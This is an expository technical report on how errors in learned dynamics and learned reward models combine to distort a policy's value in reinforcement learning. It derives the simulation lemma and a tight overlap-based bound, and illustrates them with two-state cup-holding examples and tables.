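# How errors in learned dynamics and learned rewards combine to distort an agent's value

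## What is a learned world, and in what two ways can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, shifting towards the actions that earn more numerical reward. Errors on a real robot or a live computer system are expensive, so researchers often fit a model to recorded experience and let the agent practise inside it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe two parts of such a model to learn: how the environment changes when the agent acts (the dynamics), and how much reward each action brings. They add that in many problems the designer writes down the reward rule, which leaves only the dynamics to learn.

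That shortcut fails for agents that train in generated video or text. Nobody can write a formula over raw pixels for "gather the berries", so a second model has to supply the reward. The learned dynamics and the reward model together form a learned world. Both are wrong to some degree, so an agent can seem to perform much better or much worse in a learned world than it will in reality.

### The vocabulary

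The standard formal description of a decision problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) for the next state, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. For example, a factory machine may be either good or worn (the states), and each morning the operator either runs it or services it (the actions). P gives the probability that a good machine wears out after a day's running, and r is the value of the day's output minus any service cost.

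A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state; "service the machine whenever it is worn" is one. The discount sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value V of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects,

V = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …].

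A machine that earns 1 a day for ever has a value of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. This quantity, H, is also called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of future steps that contribute substantially to the value. It need not match the length of the task. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used γ = 0.997, which makes H about 333, to train their agent Dreamer 4 to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

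Occupancy, d(s, a), is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action:

d(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γ^t Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor (1−γ) makes the shares sum to one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works out a small engine-replacement problem that starts from a good machine. The best policy there has an occupancy of 69% on the good state, against 67% of the time in the long run without discounting, because discounting favours wherever the agent starts. The reason to bother with occupancy is an identity that *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, and that turns a long recursive sum into a plain average:

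V = H × (average of r under d).

In the learned world, the same policy has value V̂ = H × (average of r̂ under d̂), where hats mark learned quantities. Errors in the learned dynamics change the distribution over which rewards are averaged, and errors in the learned reward model change the rewards themselves. Nearly all later results in the subject bound one or both of these changes.

The first change can be measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a machine has a 2% chance of breaking down tomorrow and the model predicts 5%, the total variation is 0.03. Total variation is half the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences (here 0.03 for "breaks" plus 0.03 for "runs"). Some papers, including Luo and colleagues' survey, state transition error in L1, so their formulas have an extra factor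 of 2 in the denominator.

Total variation can be a poor measure of error when states are continuous, such as positions in space. Suppose a robot arm always ends up at one point and the model predicts a point a millimetre away. The two distributions share no outcome, so their total variation is 1, the same as if the model had placed the arm in another room. For such cases theorists measure the distance between the predicted and true states, and assume Lipschitz continuity to limit how much a small displacement can matter. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For example, a reward that falls by 2 for every metre the robot strays from its target has L = 2.

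### Training without the environment

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as training a policy on trajectories from a learned dynamics model, scored by a learned reward model. The policy updates do not query the true environment.

1. Sample a start state s₀, usually from recorded data.
2. Let the policy choose an action aₜ.
3. Let the learned dynamics P̂ generate the next state.
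4. Let the reward model r̂ score the state and action.
5. After some number of steps, update the policy to make the better-scoring actions more likely, and start again.

Reality enters only through the data behind the two models. (Timor and colleagues trace the idea to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which alternated imagined transitions with real ones. The pure form drops the real ones from the policy updates altogether.)

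Dreamer 4 follows this loop closely. Its developers first trained a video model on Minecraft recordings, then added small networks, or heads, that predict actions and rewards from the model's internal representation. In the last phase, they started one imagined trajectory from each stretch of recorded play and updated only the policy and a value head, which estimates future reward. The dynamics and the reward head stayed fixed, so any errors in them lasted throughout that phase.

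The value head is there because an imagined trajectory has to stop somewhere. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training target, the λ-return:

Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1−λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁],

where v is the value head's estimate and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target leans on imagined rewards before falling back on that estimate. The value head gives no independent check on the learned world, since its own training targets come from the same imagined rewards and states.

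### Where the reward comes from

Dreamer 4 has the oldest design still in wide use, a reward head trained on rewards in the recorded data. It predicts reward from the latent state (the compressed internal description from which the model would generate a frame). A newer robotics method, *Dream to Remember* (2026), narrows the head to a success detector. This small classifier on top of the frozen world-model encoder gives a reward of 1 at each imagined step where it predicts that the task is solved, and 0 otherwise.

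When there are no recorded rewards to learn from, a vision-language model can judge the frames instead. Google DeepMind's agent SIMA 2 plays in 3D worlds from pixels, with no access to the game's internal variables. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) had Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, watch a video of each attempt and score it from 0 to 100 against a rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covers whether the agent finished the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. The team tuned the rubric's wording until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of trajectories. In one experiment, the agent practised tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, in scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces an explorable world frame by frame. One neural network therefore generated the states and another generated the reward. Google DeepMind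 has since released a successor to Genie 3, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) present in *Genie 4* as a real-time simulation with native audio and more advanced physics.

In text worlds, both the environment and the judging are expressed in language. The agent types a command, and a language model writes the output the computer would have printed. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained a model to do this in seven settings, including terminals, web search and Android phones. For a terminal, the prompt can specify a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large software install should download normally and then fail while unpacking. To train agents, the team synthesized 4,000 environments in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. For each task, it also generated a rubric-based verifier, which describes the conditions a successful run should end in and whose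 judgement is the reward.

Judges like Gemini score a whole attempt, while r̂(s, a) denotes the reward for one step. A judge's score fits this notation if the state includes the history so far and the entire reward arrives at the last step. Including the history in the state also suits the dynamics of generated worlds, since a video or language model conditions on what it has already produced.

### Two errors and a two-state example

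The transition error, δ, is the largest total variation distance between P(·|s, a) and P̂(·|s, a) over all states and actions. The reward error, ε_r, is the largest gap between r(s, a) and r̂(s, a). Both are worst cases, which simplifies the theorems but makes the errors hard to measure. Luo and colleagues point out that, for the transition error, training minimizes an average loss over the data, while the maximum over everything the agent might do is hard to check. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, so no policy's real value exceeds H.

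In generated video, a transition error may not look like an error. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the temporal coherence of a video from the consistency of the world it depicts. Each frame can follow smoothly from the one before even though a door the agent locked a minute ago is now open.

A small example from Lobel and Parr (2024), *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, shows both errors. They built it to prove that their bound on value error cannot be improved. The real world has two states. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and always returns to itself; state 2 gives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that starts in state 1 stays there, so V = H.

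The learned world can differ in two places. It can leak, moving from state 1 to state 2 with probability δ at each step, and it can misprice state 1, paying 1 − ε_r. The value in the learned world is then

V̂ = (1 − ε_r) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

A robot holds a cup and receives a reward of 1 for every time step it keeps hold. The learned dynamics have a leak if the simulated cup sometimes slips when the real one would not. A reward error here means that the success detector gives slightly too little reward for a cup held properly. At γ = 0.99 the real value is 100. A reward error of 0.01 with exact dynamics gives V̂ = 99. A leak of 0.01 with exact rewards gives V̂ of about 50, because the simulated robot spends about half of its discounted time holding the cup (state 1).

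| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| P, r | true dynamics and reward | state 1 returns to itself and pays 1 |
| P̂, r̂ | learned dynamics and reward model | state 1 leaks with probability δ and pays 1 − ε_r |
| γ, H | discount; effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | 0.99 and 100 in the numbers above |
| d, d̂ | occupancy in the real and the learned world | share of state 1: all of it; (1−γ)/(1−γ(1−δ)) |
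| V, V̂ | value in the real and the learned world | H; the formula above |

A false prediction that an episode has ended is also a leak, though the notation seems to omit it, because ending an episode is the same as moving to a state that gives 0 reward forever. Many learned worlds predict when an episode ends, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists termination signals alongside rewards as possible outputs of a world model. In *Dream to Remember*, the success classifier both provides the reward and stops the rollout once its confidence passes 0.90, so one misjudged state produces a reward error and a transition error together.

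The errors can also be optimistic. If the real world leaks and the learned one does not, the figures swap, and the robot scores 100 in simulation but about 50 on the bench. A detector can also give too high a reward, 1 + ε_r. These cases are worse for anyone who plans to deploy the agent. A reward error in one direction can also hide a leak in the other by offsetting its effect on the value.

The example contains no choices, since only one thing can happen in each state. This makes it convenient for studying how large the gap between V̂ and V can be for a policy fixed in advance, how that gap grows with δ, ε_r and H, and whether the two errors simply add up or each changes the effect of the other. But the example is too limited to cover training, which is harder to analyse because it searches for policies with a high V̂. A policy can reach a high V̂ either by doing the task well or by steering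 into states where P̂ or r̂ is wrong in its favour.

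## How far off can the value of a fixed policy be?

A fixed policy has value V̂ in the learned model and V in the real environment. The simulation lemma bounds the difference between them, given only the transition error δ and the reward error ε_r. The proof starts from an exact formula for V̂ − V and replaces each term with its worst-case value. The formula is also useful because it shows which model errors distort the value and which are harmless.

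### An exact formula for the error

Averaging over a fixed policy's actions gives one transition probability for each pair of states, P(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a), and one reward for each state, r(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a). The same averaging gives the learned versions, P̂(s′|s) and r̂(s), and it cannot increase the transition error or the reward error. Let V(s) be the value of starting in state s. If P is a matrix with one row per state, and V and r are columns, then PV gives the average value of the next state for each current state.

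The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. This is the Bellman equation, and it holds in both worlds:

V = r + γPV

V̂ = r̂ + γP̂V̂.

Subtract the first line from the second, then add and subtract γPV̂:

V̂ − V = (r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V̂ + γP(V̂ − V).

The unknown V̂ − V now stands on both sides. Collecting it on the left and inverting the matrix I − γP (I is the identity matrix) gives

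V̂ − V = (I − γP)⁻¹ [(r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V̂].

The inverse is a sum over time in disguise, I + γP + γ²P² + …, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s. Each row adds up to H. Dividing a row by H therefore gives the real occupancy d, and the identity becomes

V̂ − V = H × (average under d of the reward error plus γ(P̂ − P)V̂).

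Each state the policy visits in the real environment contributes its reward error plus its transition error weighted by the learned value of the next states. The error in the policy's value is the discounted sum of these contributions.

The second part, (P̂ − P)V̂, is the average of V̂ over the next states that the learned dynamics predict, minus its average over the next states that really occur. If a video model draws the clouds in the wrong shape but V̂ is the same under either sky, the two averages are equal and the mistake adds nothing to this part. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot will drop its cup, it moves probability from a state with a high V̂ to one with a low V̂, which makes this part negative.

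Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, make the same point about policies computed from a model. They note that the model has to be accurate only at its own value function, which they suspect people often overlook, and ask whether this is "a self-fulfilling prophecy, prone to failure?" It isn't, because if the rewards are exact and PV̂ equals P̂V̂, then V̂ satisfies the real Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so V̂ = V.

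Because V̂ = r̂ + γP̂V̂, the bracket equals V̂ − (r + γPV̂), the amount by which the learned value violates the real Bellman equation. An engineer who has V̂ can estimate this amount by averaging over a batch of real transitions and rewards, even for a video model whose next-frame probabilities nobody can write down.

Adding and subtracting γP̂V, in place of γPV̂, produces the mirror identity:

V̂ − V = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ [(r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V].

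Here the visits come from the learned world, with occupancy d̂, and the weights are values from the real world, V. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a lecture for a University of Washington course, proves the version with known rewards in three lines of matrix algebra. Both identities are exact, and each pairs a learned quantity with a real one, either d with V̂ or d̂ with V. No version uses only d̂ and V̂, the two quantities that training inside the learned world already provides.

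For the cup-holding robot in the two-state example, setting δ = 0.01, ε_r = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 gives V = 100 and V̂ = 0.95/0.0199 ≈ 47.74.

In the first identity, the real robot spends all its time holding the cup. The bracket is −0.05 − 0.99 × 0.01 × 47.74 = −0.5226, and multiplying by H = 100 gives −52.26. In the mirror identity, the bracket is larger in magnitude, −0.05 − 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = −1.04, but the simulated robot spends only 50.25% of its discounted time holding the cup. The result is again 100 × 0.5025 × (−1.04) = −52.26, which equals 47.74 − 100.

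### From the formula to a bound

To turn the first identity into a bound, replace each part of the bracket by its largest possible size. The reward part is at most ε_r. For the transition part, note that two distributions at total variation δ differ by a shift of δ of the probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V̂ lies between 0 and H, so the worst shift moves δ of the probability from a next state worth H to one worth nothing and changes the average by δH. The bracket is therefore at most ε_r + γδH in size, and the visits add up to H:

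|V̂ − V| ≤ H(ε_r + γδH) = ε_r/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)².

This is the usual modern form of the simulation lemma, which this report calls the classical bound. Some published versions have a transition term twice as large, because their proofs multiply the L1 distance (2δ) by the largest value (H). Lobel and Parr's write-up of the standard proof avoids this extra factor of 2 by first subtracting the midpoint H/2 from every value. Because the values span a range of only H, none is then larger than H/2 in magnitude.

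Transition error carries an extra factor of H because one error can affect the rewards of all later frames. If the success detector gives too little reward on one frame, the robot loses at most ε_r on that frame without affecting later ones, so the loss over H frames is at most ε_r H. If the simulated cup slips, the robot loses the reward of that frame and every later one, up to H in total. A slip could happen in any of about H frames, so a transition error of δ per frame gives a loss of up to about δH².

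Comparing expected rewards one step at a time gives the same bound. After t steps, the two state distributions differ by at most tδ in total variation, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most ε_r + tδ. The discounted sum of tδ over all steps is γδ/(1−γ)².

At H = 100, an error of 0.01 in the reward contributes at most 1 to the bound, while an error of 0.01 in the transitions contributes 99. Luo and colleagues conclude that reward error "is not severe compared to the model error" and leave it out of the next theorem in their survey. This is reasonable when the two errors are about the same size, but not when the reward model is much worse than the transition model, as may well happen when a language model assigns the rewards.

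For the bound to guarantee a value error from transitions below 1 point out of 100 at γ = 0.99, δ has to stay below about 0.0001. Jamieson analyzes an agent that learns the dynamics by sampling every state and action many times and counting how often each next state follows. In this analysis, the number of samples per state and action that guarantees a given value error for all policies at once grows as H⁴.

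### Who needed such a bound

Luo and colleagues credit the first proof of the lemma to Kearns and Singh. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári trace it to Ward Whitt in 1978 and note that others have since re-derived all or part of his results several times. They associate his work, which did not involve learning from data, with state aggregation. In state aggregation, an analyst groups the states of a large decision problem, solves the smaller problem that results, and wants to know how much worse its solution will be in the original. Whitt's bound therefore concerned the policy that is best in the simplified model, and for that policy the errors count twice.

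Kearns and Singh named the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002; conference version 1998). They were studying how an agent in an unknown environment can decide when it knows enough to stop exploring. Earlier guarantees for general decision processes held only in the limit of infinite experience. Kearns and Singh wanted an algorithm that comes close to the best possible return after a number of actions polynomial in the number of states and the horizon.

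Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), keeps statistics on each state and calls a state "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough. From the known states it builds a partial model, in which every transition to an unknown state leads to a dead end that gives no reward. The algorithm then makes two plans in this model, one that maximizes reward and one that maximizes the chance of reaching the dead end, which in reality means reaching an unknown state. Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of these plans must be worth carrying out. But a plan is useful only if its value in the model is close to its value in reality, and because the planner might return any policy, this must hold for every policy. The simulation lemma guarantees that it does, and also determines how many times the agent must try each action before a state counts as known.

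Their version limits the error of each transition probability, whereas the modern one limits the total variation of a whole row. Their condition also depends on the number of states, N. To predict values within η over T steps, each probability and each mean reward must be accurate to the order of (η/(N T G))², where G is the largest possible T-step return. The number of visits needed to make a state known grows as the fourth power of N T G/η, so doubling the number of states with G fixed multiplies the required visits by 16.

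The square comes from Kearns and Singh's proof of the lemma. They consider whole paths through the environment and set aside those that include a transition with probability below a threshold β, which are rare enough to contribute little. On the remaining paths, an error of α in a probability is a relative error of at most α/β, which compounds over T steps to a factor between (1 − α/β)^T and (1 + α/β)^T. They set β = √α because too low a threshold makes the relative error large and too high a threshold sets aside too many paths.

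According to Lobel and Parr, later work by Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced the condition on single entries with one on whole rows. This removes the number of states from the bound, as in the derivation above.

### A tight bound from overlap

The classical bound relies on a drift estimate of tδ after t steps. With δ = 0.01, this estimate reaches 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 200, though total variation can never exceed 1. The classical proof adds another δ at every step, even after it has counted all the probability as misplaced.

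Lobel and Parr fix this by tracking the overlap between the real and learned state distributions. Let Pᵗ(s) be the probability that the real agent is in state s after t steps, and P̂ᵗ(s) the same probability in the learned world, with both agents starting in the same state. The overlap in state s is the smaller of the two, mₜ(s) = min(Pᵗ(s), P̂ᵗ(s)), and the total overlap Mₜ is the sum of mₜ(s) over all states. Mₜ equals 1 minus the total variation distance between Pᵗ and P̂ᵗ. The proof has four steps.

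1. At the start the distributions are identical, so M₀ = 1.
2. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap. In both worlds, state s holds at least mₜ(s) of the probability, and both worlds pass on to s′ at least mₜ(s) times the smaller of P(s′|s) and P̂(s′|s). Summed over s′, these smaller values come to at least 1 − δ. Hence Mₜ ≥ (1 − δ)^t.
3. Suppose V is the larger value. The real expected reward at step t, minus the learned one, splits into three sums over states: Σ(Pᵗ − mₜ)r + Σmₜ(r − r̂) − Σ(P̂ᵗ − mₜ)r̂. The first is at most 1 − Mₜ, because no reward exceeds 1. The second is at most ε_r Mₜ. The third subtracts something that is never negative, so leaving it out can only raise the total. The gap at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε_r)Mₜ, which is at most 1 − (1 − ε_r)(1 − δ)^t.
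4. Multiply by γ^t and add up over all steps. Both parts are geometric series.

The result is

|V̂ − V| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_r)/(1−γ(1−δ)).

In the worst case, the learned reward is too low by ε_r at every step on the shared probability. On the rest, the real agent earns the maximum reward and the simulated agent earns nothing. If V̂ is the larger value, the same argument works with the two worlds exchanged.

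This worst case occurs in the two-state example. The shared probability shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − δ at each step, since a slipped cup never returns. The simulated robot earns 1 − ε_r on that share and nothing on the rest, while the real robot always earns 1. The gap between their values therefore equals the bound, so no better bound is possible from γ, δ and ε_r alone.

Lobel and Parr also interpret the formula as a change of discount. An agent with discount γ behaves as if the world might end at each step with probability 1 − γ, and a leak adds another way for it to end. The learned world in the example has an effective discount of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which shortens the agent's horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

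A little algebra relates the two bounds directly:

tight bound = classical bound / (1 + γδH).

In the two-state example, the simulated robot spends a share 1/(1 + γδH) of discounted time holding the cup. The classical bound corresponds to setting this share to 1 in the mirror identity, as though the cup could keep slipping after it had fallen.

The overlap argument also covers tasks with a fixed number of steps T and no discount. The tight bound for these tasks is T − (1 − ε_r)(1 − (1 − δ)^T)/δ. For 100 steps, with δ = 0.01 and ε_r = 0.05, the bound is 39.8, compared with 54.5 from the classical argument.

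### The bounds in numbers

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_r = 0.05, the classical bound is 0.05 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 5 + 99 = 104. Every policy earns between 0 and 100 in both worlds, so the difference can't exceed 100 and the classical bound adds no information. The tight bound is 100 − 47.74, or about 52. The next table varies the transition error and holds γ and ε_r fixed.

| Transition error δ | Classical bound | Tight bound |
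|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.001 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| 0.01 | 104 | 52.3 |
| 0.1 | 995 | 91.3 |

When errors are small, the two bounds are nearly equal. Lobel and Parr show that the classical bound is the first-order expansion of theirs around zero error, so it is the best linear bound when the errors are tiny. The classical bound becomes too loose to be useful once δ approaches 1 − γ, which shrinks as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.997, the discount used for Dreamer 4, a transition error of about 0.003 pushes the classical bound past the maximum even when the rewards are perfect, while the tight bound is about half the maximum.

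An error bound of about half the maximum value is still a weak guarantee. With the errors in the worked case, a policy that scores 90 in the learned world might really earn as little as 38, and one that scores 47.7, like the cup-holder, might earn anything from 0 to 100. Because the bound is tight, no analysis of the same two numbers can improve on it. A better guarantee requires smaller errors or more information about them than their maximum.

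### What the bounds assume

The tight bound requires the rewards in both worlds to lie between 0 and 1. Step 3 of the proof uses r ≤ 1 and r̂ ≥ 0, and the exchanged version uses r̂ ≤ 1 and r ≥ 0. The bound can fail if the detector gives rewards above 1. Suppose the real cup slips with probability 0.01 per step, the simulated cup never slips, and the detector gives a reward of 1.05 per step. Then V̂ is 105, V is 50.25, and the gap of 54.75 exceeds the tight bound of 52.26. The classical bound still holds because the mirror identity weights transition errors by real values, so it does not depend on the range of r̂. Clipping the reward model's output to the range from 0 to 1 fixes the problem, and it never increases the reward error because the true reward lies in that range.

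The theorems also require δ and ε_r to bound the error at every state and action, including states reached only in the learned world. This is a harsh condition for a success detector. When both the true reward and the detector's output are either 0 or 1, a single misjudged state makes ε_r equal to 1 and raises both bounds to at least H. Similarly, δ rises to 1 when the dynamics are deterministic and the prediction is slightly off, as with the robot arm that misses by a millimetre. The tight bound then becomes H − (1 − ε_r), which limits only the error in the first step's reward.

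The two identities allow a gentler version, because they contain averages over visited states and no maximum:

|V̂ − V| ≤ H × (average reward error) + γH² × (average transition error).

Both averages can be taken over d̂, or over d if r̂ stays between 0 and 1. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a lemma with averages over d̂ for known rewards, with an extra factor of 2. With averaged errors, a detector that misjudges one visited frame in 50 has an average error of 0.02 and adds 2 points to the bound at H = 100, compared with 100 in the worst-case version.

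Sampling from d̂ takes only computation, but measuring the errors there requires the true reward and true next state for each generated situation, which are often unavailable. Sampling from d supplies both, but it requires running the policy in the real environment. Both occupancies depend on the policy, so if training changes the policy, average errors measured beforehand may no longer apply.

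## Do reward errors and dynamics errors add, multiply or cancel?

The classical bound adds a reward term to a transition term, and the tight bound combines the two in one fraction. Neither shows how the errors affect each other in a particular learned world. The occupancy form of value does. In reality V = H × E_d[r], where E_d is the average under the real occupancy d, and in the learned world V̂ = H × E_d̂[r̂]. Let e = r̂ − r be the reward error at a state and action, with its sign. Substituting r̂ = r + e and rearranging gives

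V̂ − V = H × { E_d[e] + (E_d̂ − E_d)[r] + (E_d̂ − E_d)[e] },

where (E_d̂ − E_d)[r] is short for E_d̂[r] − E_d[r]. The equation is exact for any fixed policy.

E_d[e] is the reward error on the states that the policy really visits, and it is the only term left if the dynamics are exact. (E_d̂ − E_d)[r] is the only term left if the rewards are exact. It arises because wrong dynamics shift the policy's time towards states with a different true reward. The last term, (E_d̂ − E_d)[e], is the interaction term, which vanishes if either model is exact. It compares the reward model's errors on states visited too often under the learned dynamics with its errors on states visited too rarely.

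The next table shows the split for four versions of the cup task, all with γ = 0.99 and a transition error of 0.01 per step. In the first three, the simulated cup sometimes slips but the real one never does. In the fourth, the simulated cup never slips but sometimes turns from blue to red and stays red, which does not affect the true reward.

| Learned world | Reward part | Dynamics part | Interaction | V̂ − V |
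|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup slips; detector gives 0.95 for a held cup, 0 for a dropped one | −5.00 | −49.75 | +2.49 | −52.26 |
| Cup slips; detector is 0.05 too low for held and dropped cups alike | −5.00 | −49.75 | 0 | −54.75 |
| Cup slips; detector gives 1 for held and dropped cups alike | 0 | −49.75 | +49.75 | 0 |
| Cup turns red; detector gives 1 for a blue cup, 0 for a red one | 0 | 0 | −49.75 | −49.75 |

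In the red cup example, two errors that are harmless separately do damage together. With exact dynamics, the cup stays blue and the detector is always right, so V̂ = V. With an exact detector, the colour doesn't matter, so again V̂ = V. With both errors, half the value is lost. In the third row, the same kind of term has the opposite effect. The detector can't tell a dropped cup from a held one, so slipping doesn't change the predicted reward.

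### Why many bounds simply add

Many published bounds have no interaction term. They get rid of it by merging it with one of the other two.

If the reward error is averaged over generated states, the reward part and the interaction combine into E_d̂[e], and

V̂ − V = H × { E_d̂[e] + (E_d̂ − E_d)[r] }.

The two errors now add exactly. Alternatively, the interaction can join the dynamics part:

V̂ − V = H × { E_d[e] + (E_d̂ − E_d)[r̂] }.

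This version also adds exactly, with the reward error measured on real states and the dynamics error measured with the learned reward. The errors therefore add in two senses, but not if someone measures the reward error on real states and the dynamics error with the true reward, which are probably the two most natural tests to run.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an additive bound for a system that simulates each candidate with one model and scores the simulated outcome with another. Over T steps, the error in a candidate's score is at most min(1, Tε_sim) + ε_eval, where ε_sim is the simulator's error per step and ε_eval is the evaluator's error.

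*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) puts the interaction on the dynamics side. It assumes that the learned reward model is Lipschitz, which limits the effect of a displaced state, and then adds the reward model's own one-step error. Timor and colleagues assume that the true reward is Lipschitz instead, and they take the reward error as a maximum over all states, which covers the generated ones. For deterministic dynamics they prove

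|V̂ − V| ≤ H ε_r + H × γL_r(1 + L_π) / (1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) × ε_dyn,

where ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted and true next states, and L_f, L_r and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, reward and policy. (The formula requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1.) The two errors have separate coefficients, which makes the bound convenient for deciding which model to improve.

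Timor and colleagues compared their bound with the actual gap in 525 small test problems. The bound held in every one, but it was typically about 65 times as large as the gap. In a few problems, the gap came within 0.1% of the bound. Some of the looseness may arise because the bound adds absolute values, which ignores any cancellation between errors of opposite sign. The test doesn't separate this effect from the looseness due to the Lipschitz constants and the maxima.

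### How large the interaction can be

The interaction is a difference between two averages of e, so it depends on how far apart d and d̂ are and on how much e varies. In the worst case, the learned dynamics move a share of the policy's time from the state where e is lowest to the state where it is highest. The share is the total variation between the two occupancies, so

|interaction| ≤ H × TV(d, d̂) × range(e),

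where range(e) is the largest value of e minus the smallest. A reward model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere has a range of zero and cannot interact with the dynamics at all, as in the second row of the table.

The overlap argument of Lobel and Parr supplies the other factor. After t steps the total variation between the real and learned state distributions is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. Averaging this over time with weights (1 − γ)γ^t gives

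TV(d, d̂) ≤ 1 − (1−γ)/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ/(1−γ+γδ).

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.0099/0.0199, or 0.4975. If the reward error stays within ±0.05, its range is 0.1 and the interaction is at most about 5. If the error can span the whole reward range, such as 0 to 1 for a detector that only over-rewards, the interaction can reach about 50. If the detector's errors can run from −1 to 1, the interaction could in principle reach about 100.

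When δ is much smaller than 1 − γ, the bound is close to γδH² × range(e), so the two errors multiply in the bound. For a reward error within ±0.05, cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the largest interaction from 5 to 0.9 without changing the reward model.

If r̂ stays between 0 and 1, the dynamics part and the interaction together equal H × (E_d̂ − E_d)[r̂], which is at most H × TV(d, d̂), or 49.75 here, however bad the reward model is on unfamiliar states. An interaction of 99.5 is therefore possible only when a dynamics part of −49.75 offsets half of it. So an engineer who has carefully checked the reward model on real recordings from the policy in question knows that the value error is at most the reward error on those recordings plus 49.75. This bound is weak, and only a more accurate dynamics model can tighten it.

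### The worst case is less than the sum

With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.05 alone can change the value by at most 5. A transition error of 0.01 alone can change it by at most 49.75. The tight bound for both together is 52.3, which is less than the sum of 54.75. In general,

tight bound = reward alone + dynamics alone − ε_r × (dynamics alone).

The subtracted term, 0.05 × 49.75 = 2.49, is the interaction in the first row of the table. After the simulated cup falls, the robot earns no reward for the detector to underestimate, so the detector's error lowers the value only during the 50.25% of discounted time when the cup is still held.

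Another way to write the bound makes the structure clearer. The share of the value that survives both errors is the product of the shares that survive each one:

0.95 × 0.5025 = 0.4774.

Multiplying survival shares gives almost the same result as adding losses when errors are small, but the results differ considerably when errors are large. With ε_r = 0.5 and the same dynamics, the separate worst-case losses add up to 99.75, while the joint worst-case loss is 74.9.

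The combined worst case is smaller than the sum of the separate ones only if the learned reward stays between 0 and 1. In the second row of the table, the detector gives −0.05 for a dropped cup, and the errors add up to the full 54.75. Sub-additivity also applies only to worst cases, so in a particular learned world the combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate losses. In the red cup example, two errors that are harmless on their own combine into a loss of 49.75. This is consistent with sub-additivity because the detector is wrong by 1 on red cups, so ε_r = 1, and the worst case for the reward error alone is already the maximum of 100.

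### Random errors

In the worst case, the errors are arranged as badly as possible. Errors from limited data are partly random, so they may offset each other on average.

*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) studies how these errors affect the estimated value of a fixed policy when the model is built by counting. The transition probabilities P̂ are estimated from how often each transition occurred in the data, and the rewards r̂ from their observed averages. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many possible datasets. The estimated value is V̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ r̂, which is linear in r̂ but not in P̂, because P̂ is inside the matrix inverse. Reward errors alone therefore make V̂ noisy but not biased, while transition errors make it both.

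The interaction averages to zero over datasets if the reward errors are independent of the transition errors. If they are correlated, it leaves a bias of its own. Correlation arises easily when the reward depends on the next state, because both estimates then use the same recorded transitions. Suppose a cup sometimes slips when gripped, but by chance slips less often in the recordings than it really does. The data then overstate both the chance of keeping hold of the cup and the average reward for gripping it. Both errors raise the estimated value of gripping, and the interaction raises it further.

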